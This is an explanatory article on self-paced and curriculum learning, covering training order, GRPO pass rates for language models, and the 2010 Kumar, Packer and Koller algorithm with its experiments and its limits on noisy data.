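# Self-paced learning for language models: letting a model choose its own training order

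## Training order and who decides it

In self-paced learning, a machine-learning model's current results determine which examples it trains on next. The usual alternatives are a random order and a fixed curriculum, which a person sets before training starts, usually from easy to hard, and does not revise as the model changes. Kumar, Packer and Koller proposed the self-paced approach in 2010, with a rule that starts with the examples the model already predicts well and gradually adds the rest. Researchers now use the idea mainly in reinforcement learning for large language models, where they pick problems by how often the current model solves them. Most of these experiments use open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which are small compared with the leading commercial systems.

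### Loss, batches and local minima

Given the start of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the correct output. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introductory book (Lambert, 2025), defines the loss of a whole text as the sum of its tokens' losses.

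A training program updates a model using one batch, or small group of examples, at a time, because computing the loss on the entire dataset before every update would take far too long. For each batch, it works out which way each parameter should move to lower the loss on those examples, then moves them all slightly. One pass through the dataset is an epoch. By default, the program draws batches at random. Wang, Chen and Zhu point out in *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020) that a random order ignores both how complex an example is and what the model has learned so far.

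How much training order matters depends on the shape of the loss landscape, in which each point is one setting of the parameters and the height is the loss. If the landscape is a single bowl, any sensible series of downhill steps ends at the same bottom, and a better order can only get there sooner. Neural networks have landscapes with many hollows. The bottom of each hollow is a local minimum, which is lower than everything around it but not necessarily the lowest point overall, and small downhill steps cannot get out of it. The early steps depend on the early batches and strongly affect which hollow training ends up in.

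In *Curriculum Learning*, Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) argued for starting with easy examples by comparing a curriculum to a continuation method, an older optimization technique that first minimizes a smoothed version of a difficult function, then gradually restores the detail while tracking the minimum. They hypothesized that easy examples have the same effect as the smoothing. In *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, Hacohen and Weinshall (2019) showed that a curriculum does change the optimization landscape, but that under mild conditions an ideal curriculum leaves the global minimum in place. In principle, then, a good order can help training find the best solution without changing what that solution is.

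### A fixed curriculum: squares before rectangles

The definition that Bengio and colleagues gave is short. Let $P(z)$ be the distribution of examples $z$ that the model should eventually handle. At step $t$ every example gets a weight $W_t(z)$ between 0 and 1, and the program draws its training examples from

$$Q_t(z) \propto W_t(z)\,P(z).$$

The sequence counts as a curriculum if the weights never fall, if the variety of the examples (formally, the entropy of $Q_t$) keeps rising, and if every weight is 1 at the end, so that training finishes on the full target data. The definition doesn't specify what makes an example easy, so the teacher has to decide.

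In the best-known toy task from "Curriculum Learning" (Bengio et al., 2009), a network with three hidden layers sorted small grey images into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The easy set held only regular cases: squares, circles and equilateral triangles. The network trained first on the easy set and then on the general one. The researchers varied the epoch at which they switched from 0 (no curriculum) to 128, out of at most 256. They repeated each setting with 20 random starting points and always tested on the general shapes. Switching at epoch 128 gave the lowest error, but they tried no later switch, so the best moment could be later.

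The order itself seems to have mattered, at least for this task. The networks with a curriculum were trained on more examples overall, which could have explained their advantage, so Bengio and colleagues also trained a network on both sets mixed together from the start. It did significantly worse than the best curriculum and about as well as a network that switched sets at epoch 16. Training on the easy set alone gave poor results. They had also tuned the learning rate and network size for the version without a curriculum, which if anything put the curriculum at a disadvantage.

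The effect was smaller on real text. The same team trained an early language model on five-word windows from Wikipedia, first using only windows made of the 5,000 most common words and then adding 5,000 words on each pass, up to 20,000. They measured the average logarithm of the rank that the model gave to the correct last word, where lower is better. The model scored 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without it, a small but statistically significant difference. In a review of a decade of later work, Wang and colleagues answer the question of whether a curriculum helps with "yes, but not always."

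A fixed training order can fail because it doesn't adapt to what happens during training, and because examples that look easy to a person are not always easy for a model. Bengio and colleagues anticipated the first problem. They admitted that they had set the pace of their own curricula arbitrarily, and suggested that a learner should concentrate on examples near the limit of its abilities, neither too easy nor too hard. Finding those examples requires measuring the current model, so the order depends at least partly on the model's results instead of the teacher's judgment.

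### What order means at each stage

Developers train a language model in stages, and "choosing the order" means something different in each.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. Developers set the order mostly by choosing which kinds of text to use, in what proportions, and when. Some save high-quality text for the end.

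In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with good answers, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. Choosing the order means deciding which pairs come early and which to leave out. According to Lambert, this stage usually takes only one or two epochs, so a rule that reacts to the model's progress has few chances to return to an example it passed over.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers instead of imitating given ones, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score, or reward, can come from a second model trained on human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness. *PaperGym* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with automatic checks as the dominant method for training reasoning. Lambert reports that this kind of training can involve hundreds or thousands of epochs over the same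 few problems. A problem can therefore be out of the model's reach in the first epochs, half-solved later and trivial by the end, which leaves a lot of scope for a rule that selects problems according to the model's current ability. Choosing the order means choosing, at each step, which problems are worth the compute needed to generate answers.

People still make many of these choices beforehand. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a model with two variants, each trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The developers gave the variant meant for longer reasoning a harder mix of tasks, with an extra set of long mathematics problems.

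### Eight answers to one problem

In reinforcement learning, the language model is the policy, which assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. A rollout is one answer sampled from the policy. Because sampling is random, the model can get the same problem right in one rollout and wrong in another.

A verifiable reward is one that a program can compute by checking the answer. Mathematics and code suit this well because their answers can be checked deterministically, for instance against a known solution (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). In one of Lambert's examples, the model must find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The program extracts the final number from the response and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the model's solution on test inputs and compares the outputs.

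The pass rate, $p$, is the share of the current model's rollouts on a problem that are correct. If the model produces eight rollouts on the primes problem and two of them reach the correct answer, 77, the pass rate is 2/8, or 0.25. With so few rollouts, this is a rough estimate of how often the model solves the problem. A model that solves a problem a quarter of the time will fail all eight attempts about one time in ten.

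Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, scores each rollout relative to the others in its group. It subtracts the group's average reward from each of the eight rewards and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each correct rollout gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the two correct rollouts more likely and those of the six wrong ones less likely. The original experiments sampled 64 rollouts per question and used a trained reward model to assign rewards. The example here uses the version with right-or-wrong rewards that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes.

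If all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and training on the problem doesn't favor any answer over another. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens especially on tasks that are far too simple or far too difficult. This is the basic reason self-paced methods for language models look for problems that the model solves only some of the time.

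A model that trains on its own answers shapes its training data even if the problems come in random order. This helped in *DeepSeekMath*, which compared two ways of fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on sampled answers that had passed the same correctness check. One used answers from the model as it was before this training began, and the other used answers from the current model as training went on. The two did about equally well at first, but the version with fresh answers later did clearly better on two benchmarks.

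### Five things that a model's state may control

"Letting the model choose" can refer to quite different arrangements. The state of the current model may control:

1. The order of the examples. A problem that the model cannot yet solve waits until later.
2. Which examples the program uses at all. Lambert names several reasoning models whose developers kept only the problems that the starting model solved between 20% and 80% of the time.
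3. The weight of each example, meaning how strongly it moves the parameters.
4. The answers that count as correct. The program may take the model's most common answer and train on it as if it were a reference answer. Such an answer is a pseudo-label.
5. The tasks themselves. The model writes new problems and then trains on them.

Ordering and selecting training examples can both be described as weighting them. Leaving an example out gives it a weight of zero, and postponing it gives it a weight of zero now and a larger one later. These choices affect when and how much the model learns from a problem, but not the problem's reference answer. A bad rule can keep the model training on problems it has already mastered, or exclude the ones that would correct its mistakes. A better rule can later bring an excluded problem back with its reference answer unchanged.

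Letting the model determine which answers count as correct is riskier. Suppose the six wrong rollouts among the same eight all end in 78, because the model wrongly counts 1 as a prime. If the program takes the majority answer as correct, those six get +0.58 each and the two with the right answer, 77, get −1.73 each. Training then pushes the model away from the right answer, and harder per rollout than it pushes towards the wrong one. As the model's answers agree more often, its measured reward rises, and nothing inside the training loop would reveal the mistake.

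When a model writes its own tasks, they may be trivial, ambiguous or impossible. If it also writes the solutions, it may train on wrong answers. An outside check, such as running a program and looking at its output, removes much of that risk, but does little to stop the model from repeatedly writing the kinds of problems it already finds easy.

The line between an external reward and the model's own judgment is not always sharp. For open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer, developers often have a language model grade it against written criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* points out that training then depends strongly on the quality of the grader. If the grader is the model being trained, or a close copy, the model helps determine what counts as correct, even though the setup looks like an ordinary external reward.

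### Active learning and hard-example mining

Two older techniques also use the current model to select data, and it is easy to confuse them with self-paced learning.

In active learning, the program has many unlabeled examples and a limited budget for human experts, so it asks them to label the examples whose labels would be most useful, often those on which the model is most uncertain. Wang and colleagues describe the purpose as saving on labeling. Self-paced learning in its basic form already has the labels, or a program that can check answers, and aims for faster or better training. Bengio and colleagues noted that active learning commonly looks for examples near the boundary between two classes, to locate that boundary quickly. They instead envisioned training that enlarges the set of examples the learner has already mastered by adding examples from just beyond the edge of that set.

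Hard-example mining, like the original self-paced method, selects examples by the current model's loss, but it favors high losses instead of low ones. In each batch it picks the examples with the highest loss, or gives them more weight, on the assumption that they carry the most information. Wang and colleagues cite work suggesting that this suits clean datasets, while starting with easy examples suits data with many wrong labels. That makes sense, since wrong labels tend to produce high losses, so hard-example mining will keep selecting them. Both strategies have produced good results, and the survey treats the choice between them as an open problem. With GRPO and right-or-wrong rewards, however, a batch of only the hardest problems gives the model nothing to learn from, because their pass rate is zero.

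## Easiness as low loss: the 2010 algorithm

*Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models* (Kumar, Packer and Koller, 2010) deals with models that have latent, or hidden, variables, not with language models. Latent variables are facts about each example that matter for the task but are missing from the data. In one of the paper's examples, a program learns to recognize cars from photographs. Each photograph is labeled for whether it shows a car but not for where the car is, so the program has to guess the position while it is still learning what a car looks like.

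### Guessing and refitting

Training such a model usually alternates between two steps. The program first uses the current parameters to fill in the most plausible value of each hidden variable, such as the box in each photograph that looks most like a car. It then refits the parameters as if these guesses were correct. Each round either lowers the objective (the total that training tries to minimize) or leaves it unchanged, and the program stops when a round improves it by less than a set tolerance.

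Bad guesses can reinforce themselves in this loop. If the first boxes mostly land on road surface, the refitted model scores road surface highly, the next boxes land there too, and training settles in a bad local minimum. A common remedy is to train from several random starting points and keep the best result, which Kumar and colleagues considered ad hoc and computationally demanding.

They compared their method with the one that Yu and Joachims (2009) had proposed in *Learning Structural SVMs with Latent Variables*. That model, a latent structural support vector machine, gives a score $w\cdot\Phi(x,y,h)$ to every combination of an input $x$, an output $y$ and a hidden value $h$. Here $w$ stands for the parameters and $\Phi$ for a list of numerical features. The model predicts the output and hidden value with the highest score. Its loss on example $i$ is

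$$\xi_i=\max_{\hat y,\hat h}\big[w\cdot\Phi(x_i,\hat y,\hat h)+\Delta(y_i,\hat y)\big]-\max_h\, w\cdot\Phi(x_i,y_i,h),$$

where $\Delta$ is the cost of answering $\hat y$ when the correct output is $y_i$. In plain classification a mistake costs 1 and a correct answer costs 0. The loss is then zero if the correct output outscores every wrong one by at least 1, and it is exactly 1 if the correct output ties with the best wrong one. This is a different formula from the negative logarithm that language models use, but it plays the same role.

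The subtracted maximum gives the loss its many local minima. Once the program fixes each hidden value at its current best guess, that term becomes linear in $w$ and the remaining problem is convex, so standard methods can solve it. Alternating between guessing and refitting is a case of the concave-convex procedure (CCCP), called "ordinary training" below.

### Easy for a person, easy for a model

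A curriculum might prevent bad early guesses by starting with photographs in which the car is large and unobstructed, but someone has to pick those photographs. Kumar and colleagues noted that Bengio and colleagues had experimented mostly on small toy datasets with an obvious split into easy and hard, which real applications rarely offer. Ranking a real dataset by hand is laborious, and sometimes it is unclear what the ranking would mean. Kumar's group also suspected that a human ranking might not match what is easy for the algorithm, given its features.

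Later measurements on language models mostly support that suspicion. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) collected the results of more than 4,300 language models on each of six benchmarks. It estimated difficulty with a formula from educational testing, in which model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly with probability $1/(1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)})$, where the model's ability $\theta_j$ and the question's difficulty $\beta_i$ are fitted to all the results. Most human measures, such as school grade or the length of the question, had little or no correlation with these difficulties. Even the better human measures were unreliable. The number of reasoning steps in the solution had a rank correlation with difficulty of 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another.

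Surface features of the text do no better. Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage (2026), in *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, fine-tuned three small language models to judge how the meanings of two sentences relate. Sentence length, word rarity and other features that can be computed before training together explained less than 10% of the variation in how difficult the pairs were for the models. Disagreement among human annotators did correlate with the models' loss, but measuring it requires several people to label every example.

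Some evidence favors human ratings of difficulty. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear predictors on the internal states of 60 models. These recovered human difficulty ratings well, but ratings derived from language models' performance were harder to recover. As a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model trained with GRPO, the predictor of human difficulty grew stronger as test accuracy rose, while the predictor of model-derived difficulty got worse. They conclude that human ratings are the more stable signal. This seems to count mainly against scores taken once from a set of models and then kept, whereas the 2010 algorithm measures difficulty again in every round, on the model in training. Human ratings are impractical to update this way. *Think Smart, Not Hard* (2025), which uses audio questions that experts had rated for difficulty, describes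 such ratings as high in quality but prohibitively expensive, and fixed while the model changes.

### Two definitions of easiness

Kumar and colleagues considered two ways to judge from the model's current parameters whether an example is easy. An example could count as easy if the model is confident about the hidden variable, or if the model can easily predict the correct output.

The two definitions often agree, but not always, since a program that can locate the car will usually also recognize that there is one. A program that has mistakenly learned to look for road surface may be very confident about its box and still be wrong. In a photograph with two cars, the position is uncertain, but "car" is still an easy answer. Kumar and colleagues chose the second definition because certainty does not imply correctness, and because the hidden variable may have little to do with what makes the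 output easy to predict.

The second definition only makes sense because the program has the correct output for every training example throughout training. It guesses where the car is but takes the label "car" as correct. Low loss therefore means agreement with an answer from outside the model. This is a much safer basis for selecting examples than confidence, but it is not available when a model trains on its own answers.

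### From objective to threshold

To choose examples and fit parameters at the same time, Kumar and colleagues gave each of the $n$ examples a switch $v_i$, which is 1 if the example is in use and 0 if it is not. Training then looks for the parameters and switches that minimize

$$r(w)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i f_i(w)-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i,\qquad v_i\in\{0,1\}.$$

The first term, $r(w)$, penalizes large parameters. The second adds up the losses $f_i(w)$ of the examples in use. The third subtracts $1/K$ for every example in use. Without the third term, using no examples would minimize the objective.

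The selection rule follows in one line. Hold $w$ fixed, and the only part of the objective that depends on $v_i$ is

$$v_i\left(f_i(w)-\frac1K\right).$$

Switching an example on lowers the total only if the bracket is negative, which happens when the example's loss is below $1/K$. The best choice is therefore to use exactly the examples with loss below $1/K$, which is the pace threshold $\lambda$. Allowing fractional switches between 0 and 1 doesn't change this, because the expression is linear in $v_i$ and so has its minimum at 0 or 1.

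The other half is familiar. Hold the switches fixed, and what remains is the ordinary fitting problem on the selected examples, no harder than it was before. The whole algorithm runs as follows:

1. Run two rounds of ordinary training on all the data to get initial parameters.
2. With the current parameters, fill in the hidden variables.
3. Switch on the examples whose loss is below $1/K$, refit the parameters on them, and repeat both operations until they settle.
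4. Divide $K$ by 1.3, which raises the threshold by 30%, and return to step 2.
5. Stop once every example is in use and the objective no longer falls by more than the tolerance.

The program needs a model before it can measure a loss, so it first trains for two rounds on every example, including the hard ones it will then set aside. Kumar and colleagues chose the first $K$ so that the first selection included more than half of the examples, reasoning that easy examples usually outnumber difficult ones. The model determines which examples come first, but a person still determines roughly how many, and how fast the rest follow, so Wang and colleagues call the method semi-automatic.

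### Five examples and a rising threshold

Suppose $K=1$, so the threshold is 1, and five examples have losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.6 and 3.0. Including them would change the objective by −0.8, −0.5, −0.1, +0.6 and +2.0 respectively. The algorithm includes the first three, which lowers the objective by 1.4, and leaves out the other two for now.

Each division of $K$ by 1.3 multiplies the threshold by 1.3, giving 1.3, 1.69, 2.20, 2.86 and 3.71. If the losses did not change, the fourth example would enter after two divisions, when the threshold passes 1.6, and the fifth after five, when it passes 3.0. The starting losses would then determine the whole order in advance, as in a fixed curriculum.

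But refitting changes the losses. Training on the first three examples improves the fit to that group as a whole, but the loss on any one of them, or on the two excluded examples, can still rise. If the fourth example resembles the first three, its loss might drop to 1.2, and it would enter after one reduction instead of two. If the fifth conflicts with them, its loss might climb to 4.5, which would delay its entry to the sixth reduction. The third example, which barely qualified, could drop out if refitting pushed its loss above 1.

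As a model learns, its losses tend to fall on all examples while the threshold rises. Wang and colleagues point out that a steadily rising threshold may therefore let in many more hard examples in the early rounds than its designer intended. Some later versions avoid this by fixing the number of examples for each round and setting the threshold to match.

### Why easiness belongs to a set

An example's loss depends on which other examples are in use, because they affect the parameters, even though the rule seems to judge each example separately. Kumar and colleagues therefore define easiness for sets of examples. A set is easy if one choice of parameters gives all its members a low loss.

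A very small model shows how the easiness of a set differs from the easiness of a single example. Let the model be one number, $w$, with a loss of $(x-w)^2$ on a data point $x$ and no penalty on $w$. The data are 0, 1, 2, 10 and 11. Any single point can be fitted perfectly by setting $w$ equal to it, so it isn't useful to ask whether 10 alone is easy. With a threshold of 25, a set is easy if one value of $w$ keeps the loss on every point below 25. The set {0, 1, 2} is easy because $w=1$ gives losses of 1, 0 and 1, and {10, 11} is easy because $w=10.5$ gives a loss of 0.25 on each point. The set {0, 11} is not easy, because even the best value, $w=5.5$, gives a loss of 30.25 on each point.

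Ordinary training on all five points gives their mean, $w=4.8$. At that value, only the points 0, 1 and 2 have losses below the initial threshold of 25. Refitting on those three moves $w$ to 1, where the losses on 10 and 11 are 81 and 100. After five reductions of $K$, the threshold reaches about 92.8 and admits the 10. Refitting with the 10 included raises $w$ to 3.25, which makes the 11 easier by lowering its loss to about 60, so it enters in the same round without a further change in the threshold.

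Once all the examples are in use, $w$ returns to 4.8, the same value that ordinary training gave, because the loss here has only one minimum. In the models that Kumar and colleagues studied, the hidden variables create additional local minima, so the training order can affect the result.

On the same data, the alternating search can miss the best solution. If it had started at $w=10.5$ with the threshold at 25, it would have selected 10 and 11, refitted to 10.5 and stopped with an objective of −49.5, although the set {0, 1, 2} gives −73. It would have stopped there because neither reselecting the examples nor refitting the model improves the objective on its own. *GAGA* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2022) calls such a point a partial optimum and shows that the alternating search finds one at a fixed threshold. The choice of starting parameters therefore matters for self-paced learning too.

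### Four experiments

Kumar and colleagues compared the algorithm with ordinary training on four tasks, each with a different hidden variable. They mainly looked at how well each method optimized the objective, because the algorithm is meant to find better solutions to the optimization problem. A better solution may still not make fewer mistakes on new data.

| Task | Hidden variable | Average time, ordinary training | Average time, self-paced |
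|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase coreference | Links that connect mentions of the same thing | 1183 seconds | 1080 seconds |
| Motif finding in DNA | Where the pattern starts | 824 seconds | 1287 seconds |
| Handwritten digits | Rotation of the image | 18 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Object localization | Position of the animal | 362 seconds | 482 seconds |

In coreference, the program must group the noun phrases in a document that refer to the same thing, such as "Tom" and a later "he". Yu and Joachims had explained that this calls for a hidden variable because the training data include the correct groups but not which links between phrases are informative. The direct link between a name at the start of a text and a pronoun at the end, for example, may be very weak. Kumar and colleagues used 30 documents for training and 30 for testing. They ran both methods with two ways of scoring mistakes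 and 20 values of the constant $C$, which sets the weight of the losses relative to the penalty on large parameters, for 40 settings in all.

Counting only differences larger than the program's stopping tolerance, self-paced learning gave a better objective in 11 of the 40 settings and a worse one in 1. In the other 28, the two methods' objectives were about equal. The lowest test loss over all values of $C$ fell from 15.38 to 14.91 on one score and from 34.10 to 33.93 on the other. These gains are small, but training also took slightly less time.

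Motif finding provides the clearest evidence that the method avoids bad minima. The task is to predict whether a DNA sequence binds strongly to a certain protein, which depends on a short pattern, the motif, somewhere in the sequence. Kumar and colleagues picked five proteins at random from a public collection of 177. Each had about 40,000 sequences, half of them used for training. They made five splits of the data (folds) per protein and trained from four random starting points on each split, for a total of 100 runs per method. Ordinary training ended with 50% test error, no better than chance, in 18 of its 100 runs, compared with one run for self-paced learning.

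For each fold, they kept the starting point with the best objective, and most of the advantage disappeared after that selection. The average test error changed by between −0.60 and +0.09 percentage points on four of the five proteins. Nearly all of the gain came from the fourth protein, where test error fell from 35.42% to 30.84%. The paper's table shows a slightly worse objective for the second protein, at 106.60 against 106.50, although the text describes the objective as better for all five.

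That result bears on whether random restarts would have worked just as well. Yu and Joachims had found local minima to be a mild problem in their motif task, which used a much smaller set of yeast sequences, and thought a few restarts were enough. On the fourth protein here, four restarts per fold were apparently not enough. The average of 35.42%, with a standard deviation of 8.19 points across folds, is what one would expect if one fold had ended at 50% and the other four near 32%. Self-paced learning had a standard deviation of only 1.38 points on the same protein. One of its runs took up to about 1.6 times as long as an ordinary run, which is worthwhile only where restarts fail.

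Kumar and colleagues also checked whether low loss picked out sequences that a person would call easy. They measured how much the motifs in the selected sequences differed. The motifs were similar at first and became more varied as the threshold rose, as hoped. When training ended, the average difference between motifs was 0.6099 with self-paced learning and 0.6155 with ordinary training, so the self-paced motifs were only very slightly more coherent.

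The digit experiment used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The program had to tell apart the digits in four easily confused pairs: 1 and 7, 2 and 7, 3 and 8, and 8 and 9. It could rotate each image to one of 11 angles between −60 and 60 degrees before classifying it. To save computing time, the researchers compressed each image from 784 numbers to 10. Self-paced learning reached a significantly better objective in 15 runs and a worse one in 4, but its best test error was lower for only one pair, 1 and 7, and the same for the other three. It also took almost three times as long. Adding the rotation variable improved test error by 8% to 22%, depending on the pair, with either training method, which was a far larger effect than changing the order of the examples.

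In this experiment, the first selection of "easy" images could include some that the model narrowly got wrong. Here $f_i$ is $C\xi_i/n$, and Kumar and colleagues set $K$ to $10{,}000/C$. The $C$s cancel, so an image enters if its raw loss $\xi_i$ is below $n/10{,}000$. With roughly 12,000 to 13,000 training images per pair, the threshold is about 1.2 or 1.3. A tie between the right and wrong digits gives a loss of 1, so a narrow mistake can fall below the threshold.

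For object localization, the program learned to tell six kinds of mammal apart from images that didn't mark where the animal was. There were about 45 images per mammal, with 90% used for training, and again five folds. Self-paced learning reached a lower objective in every fold (4.53 against 4.70 on average) and reduced training error from 0.33% to zero. Average test error fell from 16.92% to 15.38%, but with about 26 test images per fold, that amounts to one more correct image in each of two folds.

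The paper illustrates this task with a difficult photograph of a deer. Ordinary training used the photograph from the start and ended with a box that missed the animal. The self-paced program left the photograph out of the early rounds and later placed the box accurately. This is the mechanism Kumar and colleagues had proposed, in which the program learns what to look for from clearer pictures before it has to locate the deer in a difficult one. They report that this result was typical but did not measure how often it happened.

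The experiments are good evidence that self-paced selection reaches lower objective values more often than ordinary training does. The evidence that it improves predictions is much weaker and comes largely from one protein. All four tasks used models that are linear in their features, so the results don't show how well the rule would work in a neural network, where even the refitting step has many local minima.

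### What the guarantee covers

Kumar and colleagues state one formal guarantee, that the algorithm converges to a local minimum or a saddle point of the original training problem. (At a saddle point the loss surface is flat, but the loss falls in some directions.) As $K$ shrinks, the threshold eventually exceeds every loss and all the switches are on. From then on the algorithm is ordinary CCCP on the full dataset, so it has the same convergence guarantee as CCCP.

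The selection of easy examples therefore doesn't change the final objective, only the parameters from which the last stage starts. The hope is that these parameters lead to a better local minimum, but the proof doesn't show that they do, and ordinary training has the same guarantee. The one self-paced motif run that ended at 50% error is consistent with that guarantee.

For the convergence of CCCP itself, Kumar and colleagues relied on Sriperumbudur and Lanckriet (2009), who had found the original analysis incomplete. In *On the Convergence of the Concave-Convex Procedure*, they proved that under certain conditions, including smoothness of the functions involved, any point the procedure keeps approaching is a stationary point, where the slope is zero. This kind of result is called "global convergence" because it holds from any starting point, and they warn that it does not mean the procedure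 finds the global optimum. Under the weaker of their two sets of conditions, the procedure could jump back and forth forever between two equally good points. It was still an open question whether a run that starts close to a local minimum will end up in it.

Kumar and colleagues suggested replacing the alternating search with a method that directly finds the best combination of switches and parameters. This would avoid the kind of partial optimum in which the search got stuck at 10 and 11. But it would still solve the problem only for the current guesses of the hidden variables, so bad guesses could lead to a poor solution, as before.

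The proof also doesn't cover runs that stop before the last stage, while some examples are still excluded. In *On Convergence Property of Implicit Self-paced Objective*, Ma, Liu and Meng (2017) later proved a convergence result for a fixed threshold, but only for versions in which an example's weight changes continuously with its loss. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover the 2010 rule, where the weight jumps from 1 to 0 at the threshold. Stopping early can be sensible, because a threshold high enough to admit every example also admits the mislabeled ones. Qu and colleagues note that results on noisy data tend to get worse as the threshold rises, that too low a threshold leaves the model undertrained, and that people mostly find the stopping point by trial and error.

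## What low loss cannot tell apart

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for using a curriculum: to guide training toward a better solution, and to limit the damage from noisy data. To limit the damage, training has to stop while the threshold still excludes some examples. The result then depends on what the method minimizes at that point and whether the excluded examples are the noisy ones.

### A cap on every loss

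Hold the threshold $\lambda$ fixed and set every switch to its best value. Example $i$ then adds either $f_i(w)-\lambda$ or nothing to the objective, which a single expression covers:

$$\min_{v_i\in\{0,1\}}v_i\big(f_i(w)-\lambda\big)=\min\big(f_i(w),\lambda\big)-\lambda.$$

Substituting this for every example removes the switches from the objective:

$$r(w)+\sum_{i=1}^n\min\big(f_i(w),\lambda\big)-n\lambda.$$

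The last term is a constant, so self-paced learning at a fixed threshold is ordinary training with every loss capped at $\lambda$. In the earlier example with losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.6 and 3.0 and a threshold of 1, the capped losses add up to 3.6. Subtracting the constant, 5, gives −1.4, the same value the switches gave.

When an example's loss is above the cap, a small change in the parameters doesn't change the capped loss, so the example has no effect on the next update. With an uncapped squared loss, a point has more effect on the update the further it is from $w$. If a typing error turned the 11 in the earlier points 0, 1, 2, 10 and 11 into 1,100, the mean, which ordinary training finds, would jump from 4.8 to 222.6. With losses capped at 25, the best value of $w$ is 1 with or without the error.

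Meng, Zhao and Jiang (2015), in *What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?*, proved a more general version. Let $v^*(\ell)$ be the weight that a self-paced rule gives to an example with loss $\ell$. The rule then minimizes the sum over all examples of

$$F(\ell)=\int_0^{\ell}v^*(l)\,dl.$$

For the 2010 rule, $v^*$ is 1 up to $\lambda$ and 0 beyond it, so the area under it up to $\ell$ is $F(\ell) = \min(\ell,\lambda)$. Because the weight falls as the loss grows, $F$ gets flatter, and any tangent to it lies on or above the curve. Choosing the weights amounts to drawing a tangent to $F$ at each example's current loss, and refitting the model minimizes the sum of these tangents. Refitting cannot raise the sum of the $F$ values, because the two sums start equal and the sum of the $F$ values never exceeds the sum of the tangents. Meng and colleagues conclude that the hidden objective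 never rises at a fixed threshold. They attribute the method's robustness to the flat part of $F$, where wrongly labeled examples with very high losses lose their influence. However, capping the loss can create local minima even where the original loss has none.

The benefit can be very large. Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Paced Curriculum Learning*, generated 40-by-40 matrices with a simple underlying structure and entries typically about 2 in size. They added large random errors to 40% of the entries and small ones to the rest, then tried to recover the originals. An ordinary least-squares method had a root-mean-square error of 9.39, and self-paced selection reduced it to 0.26.

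But the cap only helps while bad examples have high losses, and neural networks can eventually memorize wrong labels. *ProSelfLC* (2022) found that the loss on mislabeled data fell considerably in the later phase of ordinary training, so selection has to start before that happens. A single reading of the loss is also unreliable. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) shows that an example's loss fluctuates widely from one epoch to the next, and recommends averaging it over several epochs.

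### Three reviews with a loss of 3.0

Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and it gives the recorded label of three reviews a probability of only 5%. Each review then has a loss of about 3.0, for a different reason:

- The mislabeled review reads "Lacks depth", but the dataset lists it as positive.
- The rare review has the right label, but it is about a filmed opera, and the dataset contains hardly any reviews like it.
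- The difficult review also has the right label. It is ironic, like many others in the dataset, and the model has not yet learned to recognize irony.

A good rule would drop the mislabeled review and keep the other two. The 2010 rule excludes all three with a threshold of 1 and includes all three at full weight with a threshold of 3.5. No threshold separates the mislabeled review from the other two, and neither does any other rule that uses only the current loss.

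The first review is a real one from a standard dataset. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) found it while testing, in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, whether a model's learning history can distinguish these kinds of examples. They recorded the point after which a network always classified each training example correctly. An example whose loss stays high is learned late by this measure. In one experiment, they mixed handwritten digits with small photographs, which are more complex, and gave 10% of each a wrong label. Many correctly labeled photographs took as long to learn as the mislabeled images. In another, they built classes from subgroups of very different sizes, and the network learned the smaller subgroups later. Late learning could therefore mean that an example was mislabeled, complex or rare.

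Maini and colleagues separated these examples better by training the network further on the second half of the data and tracking what it forgot from the first. It soon forgot the mislabeled examples, forgot rare ones more slowly, and retained the complex ones. For photographs with 10% wrong labels, forgetting time ranked a random mislabeled example as more suspicious than a random correct one 94% of the time, compared with 74% for learning time. They also found that removing many of the examples the network had learned last lowered test accuracy more than removing examples at random. Discarding whatever stays hard can therefore lower test accuracy more than the wrong labels do.

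### How neglect keeps a loss high

A rare group may start with a loss only slightly higher than the rest and end up with one that is much higher. In the example with five points, 10 and 11 began with losses of about 27 and 38, not far above the threshold of 25, but leaving them out raised those losses to 81 and 100. If the threshold stayed at 25, they would never be included again.

In *Self-Paced Learning with Diversity*, Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2014) saw the same thing in video data. When they trained a detector for birthday parties, the ordinary self-paced method began with an indoor party and kept choosing indoor parties because they resembled what it had already learned. It chose outdoor parties much later. For rock climbing, it first chose only videos of outdoor bouldering, although the dataset also contained fairly easy videos of climbing walls and snowy mountains.

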